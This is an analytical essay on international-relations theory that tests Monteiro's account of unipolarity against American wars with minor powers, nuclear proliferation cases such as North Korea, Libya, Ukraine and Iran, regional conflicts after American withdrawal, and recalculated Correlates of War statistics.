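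Wohlforth suggested comparing cases from different systems that are otherwise as similar as possible. The Korean War is a useful comparison with Kuwait. In 1950 the United States defended South Korea against an invasion by North Korea, although the North had Soviet backing. When American forces then advanced into the North, China intervened and drove them back. In Vietnam, fear of another Chinese intervention helped persuade American leaders not to invade the North. Soviet and Chinese support made it much harder for the United States to overthrow the enemy government in both wars, though it did not keep the United States from fighting. Superpower protection was also uneven, since the United States removed a Marxist government from the Caribbean island of Grenada in 1983, while the Soviet Union was still a superpower.

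These cases suggest a narrower claim than Monteiro's. Unipolarity may remove a limit on how far a superpower can go once it is fighting a minor power, more than it causes such wars to start. Wohlforth also noted that alliances can spread or prolong wars, and that many scholars think Cold War rivalry made regional conflicts deadlier, so a sponsor could protect a government and still leave its people worse off.

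Later events have weakened Beckley's argument about low stakes. After September 2001, American leaders believed that weak states could help terrorists attack the United States itself, which made those states important even without a great-power rivalry. Venezuela mattered partly because some rivalry had returned. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *The US military intervention in Venezuela and the regional and geopolitical context* (2026) quotes Trump's message that "American dominance in the western hemisphere will never be questioned again" and describes it as directed in particular at foreign actors in Venezuela such as China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Venezuela's Post-Maduro Political Transition and U.S. Policy*, some members of Congress praised the operation because it stopped Venezuela from serving as a foothold for American adversaries. Beckley associated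 this kind of motive with a world of several great powers. But China could do nothing to protect Maduro, as Monteiro would have expected. An attack on a minor power may be most likely when a rival is strong enough to worry the unipole but too weak to defend its friends.

### Whether unipolarity dictates these wars

Wohlforth regarded the American interventions after 1991 as "permitted but not dictated by unipolarity", and thought the United States could learn from bad choices. After Korea and Vietnam it turned away from direct military intervention and relied more on proxies and covert operations, even though the world was still bipolar. In 2012 he hoped that the memory of Iraq would have a similar effect.

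Monteiro had already accepted part of this in 2011. He wrote that his theory did not predict which states would fight, and that a full explanation of any war would have to include the decisions that made bargaining fail. In Waltz's phrase, structures only "shape and shove". In 2015 he added that the United States had returned to defensive dominance in the Middle East after its wars there proved more expensive than it expected. This is much the same as the learning Wohlforth describes, and it is hard to reconcile with Monteiro's earlier prediction that significant conflict would continue for as long as American power remained preponderant. If the unipole can learn from its wars, the number of wars should depend on what it has learned as well as on how strong it is.

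Layne went further than Monteiro and argued that a unipole is easily drawn into military adventures because nobody can stop it, and attacks small states to show larger ones how tough it is. Monteiro answered that this does not explain why a unipole fights at some times and not at others. War also hurts the strong side, which would rather get what it wants by threats. He thought wars happen partly because small states refuse to give in, fearing that one concession will lead to more demands. Monteiro better explains why threats fail, but Layne's account fits Afghanistan and Venezuela at least as well as a theory about preventing the spread of nuclear weapons does.

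Wohlforth also objected that the theory covers only a small part of the fighting. The United States quickly overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq, and both wars then became long struggles between new governments and domestic insurgents. He estimated that these two campaigns accounted for well over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of all American wars between 1990 and 2012. Monteiro's argument is about why states attack other states, and his 2015 response did not extend it to insurgencies. He could still reply that without the invasions there would have been no insurgencies, but deciding to stay and rebuild a country is separate from deciding to attack it, and most of the deaths resulted from staying.

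The occupations also show how badly a government can misjudge *c*. A unipole that expects a war to cost 0.3 will attack in the two-period example, even if the war eventually costs 0.7 and peace would have been better for it.

In Venezuela, the United States removed the president and made agreements with the government he left behind, and by November 2026 it had not had to fight an insurgency there. This may be the kind of learning that Wohlforth hoped for, since it avoided the most destructive part of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. But it also makes attacking easier, so a unipole that learns to avoid occupations might fight shorter wars but start more of them.

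## Nuclear weapons as minor powers' answer to the unipole

A minor power that fears the fate of Saddam Hussein or Maduro cannot build an army to match the American one, but it might be able to build nuclear weapons. Nine states have them, and the United States has not invaded any of the other eight since they built theirs. Several governments that tried to build them came under attack before they finished.

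### From minor power to major power

Iraq in 2003 failed Monteiro's test for a major power because it had no plausible chance of avoiding defeat by the United States. Nuclear weapons can change that without improving a country's army. An invader might still reach the capital, but it would risk losing one of its own cities or an ally's, and few war aims are worth that. In *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro (2016) argue that the resulting shift in power differs in kind from most, and perhaps all, other military changes.

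One test explosion is not enough. The weapons protect a country only if its enemy expects some of them to survive an attack. Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each weapon, independently of the others. If the country has *n* weapons, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

With five weapons this is 41 percent, and with 50 it is 99.5 percent. (In practice the chances are not independent, since an attacker that learns how a country hides one launcher may be able to find the rest.) A 41 percent chance of losing a city would deter most governments, so even a small arsenal gives some protection, although an unfinished one gives none.

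The dangerous period therefore begins when an enemy notices the programme and ends when some weapons could probably survive a strike. During those years the country is no safer than before, but its enemy now has a reason to attack and a limited time to do so. This is the preventive motive from the two-period example, with an unusually large and sudden loss for the unipole if it waits.

### Willingness and opportunity

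In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) argued that a state needs both willingness and opportunity to get through this period. It is willing to build the bomb if the gain in security exceeds the cost of the programme. It has the opportunity if its adversaries would be worse off attacking it than letting it succeed.

A reliable ally reduces a state's need for the bomb but also makes it more dangerous for an enemy to attack the state's nuclear programme. New nuclear states emerge when an ally is strong enough to discourage an attack but not reliable enough to make the bomb unnecessary.

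In this invented example, the programme costs 3 and the adversary loses 6 if the state gets the bomb. The state builds the bomb only if the first number in its row is above 3 and the second is above 6.

| Position of the state | Security gain from the bomb | Adversary's cost of attacking | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No serious threat | 1 | 2 | Does not want it | Brazil |
| Threatened, weak, no ally | 10 | 2 | Wants it but cannot get it | Iraq |
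| Threatened, reliable ally | 1 | 9 | Does not want it | West Germany |
| Threatened, weak, unreliable ally | 6 | 8 | Builds it | Pakistan |
| Threatened, strong, no ally | 5 | 9 | Builds it | Soviet Union |

The 2014 article tested the argument on the Soviet Union, Iraq, Pakistan, South Korea and West Germany, and the book extended it to sixteen countries. Some American officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, but its army could have done great damage in the war that followed. Pakistan was weaker than India and had American support during the Soviet war in Afghanistan, but no firm American promise to defend it against India. South Korea gave up its programme in the 1970s under American pressure. Debs and Monteiro conclude that a protector can stop a weak ally from getting nuclear weapons by threatening to abandon it, but has to offer a strong ally more protection.

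They also found that every state that had acquired the bomb had faced a serious threat, and that every weak state among them had a nuclear-armed ally. The usual description of nuclear weapons as "weapons of the weak" is therefore misleading. The weak states that would gain most from them are also the easiest to attack before they can build them.

Only ten states have built nuclear weapons, so these patterns rest on few cases, and some of the classifications are debatable. The book's chapter on "loose allies" includes neutral Sweden and isolated South Africa as well as Pakistan and Taiwan. A category that broad makes it easy to find some ally for a state that succeeded. The finding about weak states without allies is more convincing, because events since 2016 could have contradicted it and have not.

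### North Korea

North Korea's programme dates from the 1960s, and the Clinton administration came close to war over it in 1994. Monteiro argued that North Korea avoided openly crossing the nuclear threshold while the United States was defending the status quo, and moved quickly once American strategy became more aggressive in late 2001. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first device in October 2006. The United States has not invaded the country, which by SIPRI's estimate had assembled about 50 warheads by January 2025 and had enough material for up to 40 more.

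The United States has not invaded North Korea since its first nuclear test, but it had not invaded in the five decades between the Korean War and that test either. North Korea's artillery within range of Seoul and its defence treaty with China made an attack dangerous long before it had a bomb, and probably explain how it survived the years of developing one. The bomb gives it better protection against later changes, such as China losing interest in defending it.

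North Korea's treaty with China is hard to reconcile with Monteiro's account of unipolarity, in which minor powers have no sponsor because there is no second great power. Monteiro classes China as only a major power, yet Debs and Monteiro treat North Korea as having an ally. A major power can apparently protect a neighbour, even if it cannot protect a country as far away as Venezuela.

### Libya and Ukraine

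Muammar Gaddafi announced in December 2003 that Libya would give up its nuclear programme. Libya had bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan but was still years from a weapon. The United States and Britain restored normal relations with Libya. When Gaddafi's forces tried to crush an uprising in 2011, NATO bombed them under a UN mandate to protect civilians, and rebels killed him that October. During the bombing, North Korea's foreign ministry described the disarmament deal as a trick to leave Libya defenceless.

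The same lesson, which many people have drawn, assumes that Gaddafi could have had a working arsenal by 2011. Libya was weak and had no nuclear-armed ally, so Debs and Monteiro would have expected someone to stop it from building one. The uprising also began for domestic reasons. The case is better evidence that the unipole cannot make lasting promises. Nobody in Washington planned in 2003 to overthrow Gaddafi eight years later, and the governments that overthrew him were not the ones that had made the deal.

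Ukraine had about 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads on its territory when it became independent, though Moscow controlled the codes needed to use them. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders, and Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia. None of the three promised to fight for Ukraine. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

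A Ukraine with its own nuclear force would have been a much riskier target. But it would first have had to take control of the weapons and learn to maintain them, next to a stronger Russia and against American opposition. It would have had no ally during that dangerous period. The threat came from a neighbour rather than the unipole, which fits Beckley's view of proliferation better than Monteiro's. American policy still mattered, because the United States pressed Ukraine to disarm without offering it an alliance.

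### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran stopped short of building a weapon for years. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran*, Iran probably decided to seek one in the mid-1980s because of its war with Iraq. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, believes Iran had an organized weapons programme until 2003. In 2015 Iran agreed to cut its stock of enriched uranium by 98 percent in return for sanctions relief, but Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018. In April 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, a short step from the 90 percent used in weapons. According to the Associated Press' *US–Iran nuclear timeline*, an adviser to the supreme leader said in 2022 that Iran could build a bomb but had not decided whether to.

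This policy might have given Iran some of the bomb's deterrent value without provoking an attack. The policy also depended on Iran's missiles, air defences and armed allies, such as Hezbollah in Lebanon. Israel badly damaged all of these in 2024, and the friendly government in Syria fell that December. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, attacking Iran would now do the attacker much less harm, while a nuclear-armed Iran would be as unwelcome as ever.

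On 12 June 2025 the IAEA declared Iran in breach of its obligations, for the first time in twenty years. Israel attacked the next day, while Iran and the United States were still negotiating. On 21 June the United States struck nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and Trump announced a ceasefire two days later. He said the strikes had "totally obliterated" the sites. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said in an interview reported by Michigan Public that the damage was severe but not total. He thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months, because it still had the knowledge and the industry.

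Iran refused to end all enrichment, and on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked it again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump wanted to destroy Iran's missiles and navy, end its support for armed groups and prevent it from ever getting a nuclear weapon. He also urged Iranians to take over their government. A ceasefire followed in April and an interim agreement in June, but the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026) reports that fighting later resumed. On 5 December Iran's foreign minister said the country would return to diplomacy if the United States accepted its demands, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran ready to restart diplomacy if US agrees to Tehran's demands*.

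The 2025 attack fits Monteiro's argument about preventive war well, except that a regional rival started it and the unipole joined in. The 2026 war fits less well. Iran's known enrichment plants were already destroyed or badly damaged, and The New Arab reported in March that the IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. A campaign to change the government and disarm the country goes far beyond stopping Iran from building a bomb, and is closer to what Monteiro calls offensive dominance.

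Nobody outside Iran knows the exact state of the programme now. The IAEA's last estimate was 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, potentially enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors have not been able to check the stockpile since June 2025. In The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear chief* (2026), Grossi's best estimate is that most of it is still at Isfahan. Iran declared another enrichment plant there the day before the first Israeli attack. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency admitting in November that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

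Iran says it will not discuss inspections while Trump threatens further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). The bombing has therefore made it harder for Iran to build a weapon, but also harder to find out whether it is building one. That uncertainty could lead to another attack, as similar uncertainty did in Iraq. In *US–Iran ceasefire* (2026), Chatham House asks whether the United States can credibly promise not to strike again. It is difficult to see how it could, since one attack interrupted negotiations and the other followed their failure.

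### New programmes since 1991

If unipolarity gives minor powers a strong reason to want the bomb, more of them should have tried to build it. Beckley objected in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues that no country had started a new nuclear weapons programme since 1991. Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea had all begun theirs during the Cold War.

Syria is probably an exception. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that American intelligence identified as a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help and designed to produce plutonium. Construction had apparently begun around 2001. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor, and in 2025 it reported particles of processed uranium at a related site. The Syrian government denied the allegations at the time, and investigators never found a plant for separating the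 plutonium. But a secret reactor unsuited to generating electricity had few plausible uses other than making plutonium for weapons.

That makes one probable new programme in the 35 years after 1991, compared with more than twenty in the 45 years before. Some American allies have talked about weapons of their own, but no other new programme has clearly come to light. The comparison is not entirely fair, because by 1991 many of the countries most able to build a bomb had already tried, and most governments had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Secret programmes may also remain unknown for years. Beckley's objection still holds after allowing for these factors.

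Debs and Monteiro answer that American superiority may make the bomb more attractive to America's enemies but also more dangerous to seek, so they expect few new nuclear states while that superiority lasts. This is plausible, but it means that finding few new nuclear states would support both their theory and Beckley's. It also weakens Monteiro's original argument about war, since the unipole has no nuclear programme to prevent when a government is too frightened to start one.

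The motives behind the programmes are more informative. Beckley argued that states seek nuclear weapons mainly because of local threats, which exist whatever the number of great powers. Iran's war with Iraq, Syria's conflict with Israel and Pakistan's rivalry with India all fit this description. Monteiro pointed out that Iran's programme gained momentum after the Cold War. He attributed this mainly to the larger American presence in the region after 1991, but also to the discovery of Iraq's secret programme and to a new supreme leader who favoured nuclear weapons. North Korea supports his argument best, because its main enemy is the United States.

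Threats from local rivals cannot always be separated from the threat posed by the United States. American support makes Israel and South Korea more dangerous to their enemies, but both had that support before 1991 as well. The record suggests that local conflicts start most programmes, and that American policy affects how urgently governments pursue them and whether they complete them.

### Whether more nuclear states would bring peace

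Waltz believed that a country could reliably protect itself from a dominant power only with its own nuclear force. Campbell Craig, an international relations scholar, took this further in 2009, arguing that fear of the United States would lead more states to acquire nuclear weapons, and that this would eventually make a unipolar world peaceful. The United States would still have the strongest conventional forces, but every state it might want to attack could retaliate, so all the recalcitrant minor powers would have become major powers in Monteiro's terms.

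Monteiro replied that Craig had ignored the danger of war while states were trying to get the bomb. A world of secure nuclear states might be peaceful, but each new nuclear state would first have to survive a period when an attack could still stop it from getting the bomb. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the Syrian one in 2007, and the attacks on Iran were much larger. Not every strike leads to a war, since Syria did not retaliate. But the danger is serious enough that Craig needs to explain how weak states would survive this period.

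Waltz claimed in 2003 that no country in the previous half-century had stopped another that was determined to get nuclear weapons. Iraq is a strong counterexample, unless a government that gave up under bombing and sanctions doesn't count as determined.

Nuclear weapons have not prevented all attacks on countries that have them, either. India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and exchanged air and missile strikes in May 2025. Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024, although Israel has had nuclear weapons for decades. The bomb seems to protect a country from conquest much better than from limited attacks. That would still be a large gain for a government in Saddam's position, since the unipole could punish it but not safely overthrow it.

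The states in that position are mostly weak and lack a nuclear-armed ally, and none has ever built a nuclear weapon. If that pattern continues, nuclear weapons will spread mainly to states that already have some other protection, and the unipole will still be free to attack the rest.

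## What happens where the unipole withdraws

Monteiro defines disengagement as a strategy in which the unipole stays out of the balance of power in other regions and lets other states change borders and alliances as they like. He thinks this is the best strategy for a unipole whose only aim is to stay out of war, because it would have little reason to fight minor powers. But the unipole would also stop restraining other states, and he expects some of them to go to war with one another.

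### Each region on its own

Monteiro treats each region the unipole leaves as a small international system. In a region with one dominant state, that state would frighten its neighbours as a global unipole frightens other states. Two strong states would concentrate on each other, and neither could turn to a third for help if it fell behind. Three or more might ally against one of the others, misjudge one another's strength, or leave someone else to resist an aggressor.

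He takes these mechanisms from older theories about great powers, and scholars have never agreed on whether two powers or several are more dangerous, so his conclusion is modest. In the 2015 roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, he said he saw no reason to expect an abandoned region to be more peaceful than it would be in a world with several great powers, and that the unipole's strategy affects the type of conflict but not its level. He therefore claims only that withdrawal would change which countries fight, not that it would cause more war overall.

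Monteiro expects even a disengaged unipole to feel threatened if a single state came to dominate an important region, since that state could become a rival. China is the obvious candidate in East Asia, so an American withdrawal from there might not last.

### Why a partial withdrawal might not help

According to Monteiro, disengagement keeps the unipole out of war only if it is both worldwide and complete. The unipole would have to leave every region except its own, end its alliances, withdraw its guarantees and bring its troops home. If it left Europe but stayed in the Middle East, it would go on making enemies there, and weak governments elsewhere would see what could happen to them. If it closed its bases but kept its guarantees, nobody could be sure when it would return, so minor powers would arm as if it had never left. The unipole would still fight wars, and so would states in the regions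 it had partly abandoned.

Suppose a government would lose 100 if the unipole overthrew it, and can remove the danger by spending 3 on arms. It should arm whenever the chance of an attack is above 3 percent. A partial withdrawal that cuts the chance from 20 to 5 percent makes the government much safer but does not change its decision. If the withdrawal cut the chance to 2 percent, the government would stop arming, even though some American troops remained abroad. Monteiro assumes that the risk stays above the threshold until the last commitment is gone, but he gives no evidence for this.

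Monteiro's own reasoning about broken promises also casts doubt on complete withdrawal. A unipole that brings its forces home can send them back, so a minor power has little reason to trust its promise to stay away. Monteiro acknowledges that the unipole also cannot disengage from its own region, so a government in Asia could still watch American forces capture the president of Venezuela. The unipole might reassure everyone by dismantling the forces that let it fight overseas, but then it might no longer be a unipole.

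Taliaferro doubted that any American president would try complete withdrawal unless there were a catastrophic economic collapse. He noted that Monteiro's conditions are stricter than most critics of American policy recommend.

### Engagement or restraint

Those critics include Barry Posen, Stephen Walt and Christopher Layne. They argue that American allies can afford to defend themselves, that American power abroad provokes resistance, and that alliances could pull the United States into wars that don't concern it. Many of them favour "offshore balancing", in which the United States keeps its forces at a distance, lets local powers contain an ambitious neighbour, and steps in only if they are about to fail.

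Monteiro classifies offshore balancing as a form of defensive dominance because the unipole still intends to intervene. If he is right, the critics' policy would weaken the protection of American allies without calming American enemies. The critics could answer that fewer bases and guarantees would still mean fewer quarrels, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

Brooks, Ikenberry and Wohlforth (2012), in *Don't Come Home, America*, defended the existing policy, which they called "deep engagement". They repeated Wohlforth's argument that American guarantees calm regional rivalries, and added that the guarantees give Washington influence over its allies. They found little evidence that the policy's cost slowed American growth, and noted that military spending was 4.5 percent of output in 2012, when the war in Afghanistan was still going on.

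Brooks and colleagues divided the opposing case into two arguments. The first is that Europe and Asia would stay peaceful without the United States, because conquest is expensive and governments can signal that they mean no harm. Brooks and colleagues replied that this holds only if states want nothing except security, and that many also want status or influence. The second argument is that wars there need not concern the United States. They answered that such wars could spread nuclear weapons and speed up the development of rival armies, and that anyone who wants to be able to contain China later must keep most of the Asian alliances now, so withdrawing would save much less.

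Mueller (2020) argued instead, in *"Pax Americana" Is a Myth*, that aversion to war has kept the peace and that American power has had little to do with it. He pointed out that Europe had gone 75 years without a substantial war between states, perhaps its longest such period ever. If he is right, American withdrawal should make little difference. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine two years later showed that aversion to war did not restrain at least one European government.

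### Do allies drag the United States into wars?

Since the Second World War, the United States has signed defence pacts with more than 60 countries, which contain a quarter of the world's people. In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, Beckley (2015) examined every American military conflict since 1948 and found only five in 65 years where formal alliance commitments may have driven American involvement: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even these were doubtful, because the United States had other reasons to get involved or carefully limited what it did for its allies.

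He also found at least four cases in which alliances kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which it broke a commitment or stopped an ally from attacking someone else. Because he studied only conflicts that happened, he probably missed conflicts that alliances prevented. Brooks and colleagues cite a study of nearly two centuries by Jesse Johnson and Brett Ashley Leeds, which found that defensive alliances deter attacks and found no evidence that they embolden the states they protect.

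This is good evidence against the idea that treaties routinely force the United States to fight, but weaker evidence that engagement is safe. One of the five cases is Vietnam, which killed more Americans than all their later wars combined, so even a few cases could do great harm. The study also looks at formal obligations, and some of the most important American partners have none. Israel has no defence treaty with the United States, yet the United States joined its war against Iran in June 2025 after eight days. A count of treaty commitments would not show whether Israel drew the United States in or gave it an opportunity it wanted.

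Beckley blames American overreach on leaders who define the national interest too broadly and underestimate what wars will cost. He thinks giving up allies could make this worse, since allies sometimes advise against a war. But leaders with bases and forces all over the world can act on bad judgement more easily. Brooks and colleagues concede that deep engagement makes American use of force more likely than true disengagement would. They add that much of the temptation to use force would remain if the United States kept its forces waiting offshore.

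### Kargil

Monteiro (2014), in *Conflict in the Post–Cold War Era*, acknowledges that no preponderant power has ever disengaged from the whole world. As indirect support, he cites predictions that American withdrawal would lead to arms races and regional wars. Those predictions come largely from people arguing for American engagement, so they show that the idea that withdrawal causes conflict is widely believed, but not that it is true. The available cases involve a United States that was distracted, only partly committed or losing interest.

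In 2011, Monteiro counted the Kargil War as the only war between major powers under unipolarity, and he linked it to American distraction in Kosovo. The timing supports that link less than it seems to, because many histories date the first Pakistani crossings to the winter of 1998–99, before NATO started bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999. Pakistan also had local reasons to act then, as Indian troops left many of the high posts empty in winter.

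The end of the Kargil war is better evidence. On 4 July 1999, after the fighting in Kosovo had stopped, President Clinton demanded that Pakistan withdraw, and it had done so by 26 July. India was already retaking the heights, so American pressure was not the only reason. But the United States did help to end a war between two nuclear-armed states, which is what advocates of engagement say it does. Monteiro classifies Kargil as a case of defensive dominance. Kargil suggests that a busy unipole is slower to intervene, but it is little evidence of what would happen if the unipole never intervened.

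### The Congo wars

American interest in central Africa fell sharply after the Cold War. Mobutu Sese Seko, the ruler of Zaire, had been an American client. When rebels invaded from Angola in 1978, French and Belgian troops saved him with the help of American transport aircraft. By the early 1990s the United States had cut off most of its aid to him. After losing soldiers in Somalia in 1993, it was also reluctant to send troops to Africa.

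After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, more than a million Hutu refugees fled to Zaire. Among them were about 30,000 soldiers of the defeated army, some of whom began raiding Rwanda. In 1996 Rwanda sent troops into Zaire to support a rebellion by Congolese Tutsis. Uganda, Burundi and Angola also wanted to get rid of Zaire's president, Mobutu, who sheltered rebels against all of them. The rebel leader Laurent Kabila took the capital in May 1997 and renamed the country the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

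Kabila soon turned against his sponsors and recruited the Hutu fighters he had been helping to defeat. In August 1998 Rwanda and Uganda tried to remove him too, flying soldiers to an airbase 250 miles west of the capital, but this time Angola and Zimbabwe took his side. *Explaining the Great War in Africa* (Williams 2013) compares the resulting war, in which a chain of alliances drew in nine African states, with 1914. Their borders were easy to cross, and each government could threaten another by arming the other's rebels, so attacking first seemed safer than waiting.

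The Congo wars are the closest match to Monteiro's description of a region with several powers. In 1996 a group of states jointly attacked Zaire, a weak state, and in 1998 Rwanda and Uganda misjudged who would defend it. Mobutu had outside protection in 1978, and the comparison suggests that losing it mattered.

It is much harder to show that American withdrawal caused the wars. The genocide and the refugee crisis were more immediate causes, and Williams also lists disputes over land, minerals and ethnicity. He traces the habit of sponsoring neighbours' rebels to the 1980s, before the United States lost interest. The United States also did not disengage completely, since it gave Rwanda aid and military training in those years. During the Cold War, superpower involvement had helped prolong wars in Angola and the Horn of Africa. The Congo wars show that a very large war can start in a neglected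 region, but not that American attention would have made the region peaceful.

### Ukraine

The United States was still engaged in Europe in 2022. It led NATO, kept tens of thousands of troops on the continent and had been arming and training Ukrainian forces for years. But it had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine, which had given up the nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s, and President Biden had said in December 2021 that he was not considering sending American troops.

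Supporters of engagement can point out that Russia attacked Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, when neither belonged to NATO, but not the Baltic states, which had joined in 2004. This suggests that American guarantees deter attacks, though Russian leaders may also have cared more about Ukraine than about Estonia. Advocates of restraint reply that the United States helped create the danger. An article in The American Conservative argues that pushing NATO expansion towards Georgia and Ukraine was destabilizing and helped cause the 2008 war, though it accepts that a smaller American role might encourage other major powers to be more aggressive.

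Both sides have a point about NATO's declaration of April 2008 that Ukraine and Georgia would one day become members. It gave Russia a reason to act before they joined and gave them no protection in the meantime. Monteiro warned of a similar problem when he argued that incomplete disengagement combines the problems of staying with those of leaving. However, his warning was about frightened minor powers, and Russia, whether frightened or ambitious, had thousands of nuclear weapons. He expected states with that much security to accept the status quo while the unipole defended it. The invasion therefore supports his view of half-measures better than his view of major powers.

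### Allies and the bomb

Allies that doubt American protection will probably look for a substitute. When President Nixon started to reduce American commitments in Asia, South Korea began a nuclear programme, which it later gave up, and arranged to buy a plutonium plant from France. In 1975, after the United States had pressed it to stop, its government indicated that it would need to resume the work if it lost American nuclear protection.

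Similar doubts returned in 2025. In February Friedrich Merz, soon to be German chancellor, called for talks with Britain and France about nuclear protection, and in July Britain and France agreed to coordinate their nuclear forces. *Macron's Nuclear Gamble* (Jaques-Apke and Wojtowicz, 2026) describes a March 2026 speech in which the French president broke with four decades of nuclear policy as part of an attempt to build a European deterrent. German troops were due to join a French nuclear exercise for the first time in 2026, according to RUSI's *Europe Started Talking Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), which criticises Europeans for still having no agreed plan for responding together in a crisis. Germany is not allowed to build its own nuclear weapons, but *Funding Trident won't solve Germany's nuclear dilemma* (Hoyer, 2026) discusses reports that it wants to help pay for Britain's.

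These governments are preparing for less American protection, as Monteiro would expect. But Germany has responded by moving closer to France, even though a region of several strong states was supposed to become more competitive. A shared fear of Russia probably explains much of this, and the democratic government and common institutions that Ikenberry emphasizes may too. In 2012 Brooks and colleagues noted that few experts expected great-power rivalry to return to Europe if the United States left. The experts worried much more about East Asia, where Japanese and South Korean nuclear weapons could alarm China.

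Polls have found for years that most South Koreans favour their country having its own nuclear weapons. The American writer Francis Sempa reported in 2026 that people in both South Korea and Japan were increasingly debating whether American protection was enough. He thought the United States could still reassure both countries by modernizing its arsenal and missile defences. Neither government has announced a weapons programme. A government that did would face dangerous years before its weapons were ready, with China and North Korea nearby and an American guarantee it no longer trusted.

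## What the war counts since 1991 show

Monteiro counted wars since 1816 to support his argument. By his figures, great powers spent 18 percent of their time at war when there were several of them, 16 percent when there were two, and 59 percent when the United States was the only one. Wohlforth replied that the world had never been more peaceful. Both can be right, because Monteiro measured how often the strongest states fought, while Wohlforth measured the total amount of fighting.

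### How Monteiro counted

Monteiro took his list of wars from the Correlates of War project, which counts a conflict as a war only if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths. The project sorts wars by who fights them. An interstate war is fought between recognized states, as Sarkees (2023) explains in *Inter-state Wars (Version 4.0)*, and fighting between a state and an insurgent group belongs in another category.

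His unit is the great-power year, which is one great power for one year. Eight states were great powers at some point between 1816 and 1945. Together they add up to 791 great-power years over 130 calendar years, an average of about six great powers at a time.

| | Multipolarity, 1816–1945 | Bipolarity, 1946–89 | Unipolarity, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 130 | 44 | 22 |
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
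| Great-power years at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per 100 great-power years | 4.2 | 3.4 | 18.2 |
| Wars per 100 calendar years | 25 | 7 | 18 |

The last row, which is not in Monteiro's article, shows his wars per calendar year. Multipolarity has the highest rate of the three systems, and unipolarity the second highest. Monteiro describes the 4.2 percent as the probability that a war involving a great power would break out "in any given year", but it is the rate for each great power. With six great powers, such a war began about every four years.

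This recalculation works only if the 33 are separate wars, and they almost certainly are. If Monteiro had counted each great power's entry into a war, the two world wars would account for 15 of the 33. The Crimean War, the three wars of German unification and the Russo-Japanese War would bring the total to 27, leaving six for all other wars. Great powers fought far more than that in those years, including two wars between Russia and Turkey and several Japanese campaigns in China.

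Calendar years are the better unit for measuring how often wars of this kind occur, but great-power years are better for testing whether a unipole fights more often than great powers used to. Monteiro's multipolar rate per great-power year is still too low, because he counts the First World War once although eight great powers fought in it. Counting every entry into the two world wars raises the rate from 4.2 to 5.8 percent, still well below the unipolar rate of 18.2 percent.

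The sample since 1945 is also very small, with only seven wars involving a great power between 1946 and 2011. If those wars had been scattered at random over the 66 years, the chance of four or more falling in the last 22 years would be about 17 percent. If they had been scattered at random over great-power years, counting one for each great power in each year, the chance would be about 3 percent. The rise after 1989 could therefore easily be luck if the world as a whole has a fixed risk of such wars, but probably isn't if each great power has its own fixed risk.

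The figure of 59 percent depends heavily on two occupations. Monteiro's 13 years of war are 1991, 1999 and every year from 2001 to 2011. Wohlforth called this "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". The United States spent most of those years in the two countries helping new governments fight insurgents. It fought another government in only four of the 22 years (1991, 1999, 2001 and 2003), or 18 percent, the same share as under multipolarity. The higher figure is a fair measure of the burden unipolarity placed on the American armed forces, but the lower one suits Monteiro's theory better because the theory is about wars between states.

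The underlying list also has errors. Reiter, Stam and Horowitz (2016) concluded in *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* that more than 30 percent of the list's 95 interstate wars needed a correction to at least one important entry, such as who took part or who started the war. One of their additions is Soviet participation in the Korean War. Including it would add four great-power years at war to the bipolar period, raising the period's share of great-power years spent at war from 16 to 20 percent. It would also count the two superpowers as having fought each other.

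After these adjustments, the table no longer shows that a unipolar world has more wars. It still suggests that the United States started or joined wars against other states more often after 1989 than a typical great power did before.

### The most peaceful period on record?

Wohlforth's reply listed other ways to measure war: the number of wars, the number of people they kill, a state's likelihood of being at war in a given year, the share of output that states spend on armed forces, and a person's likelihood of dying in organized violence. He wrote in 2012 that, by all of these measures, people were living in the most peaceful period since the modern system of states took shape in the seventeenth century. He also pointed out that Monteiro had said he would not compare unipolarity with other systems, then called it the most conflict-prone system a few pages later.

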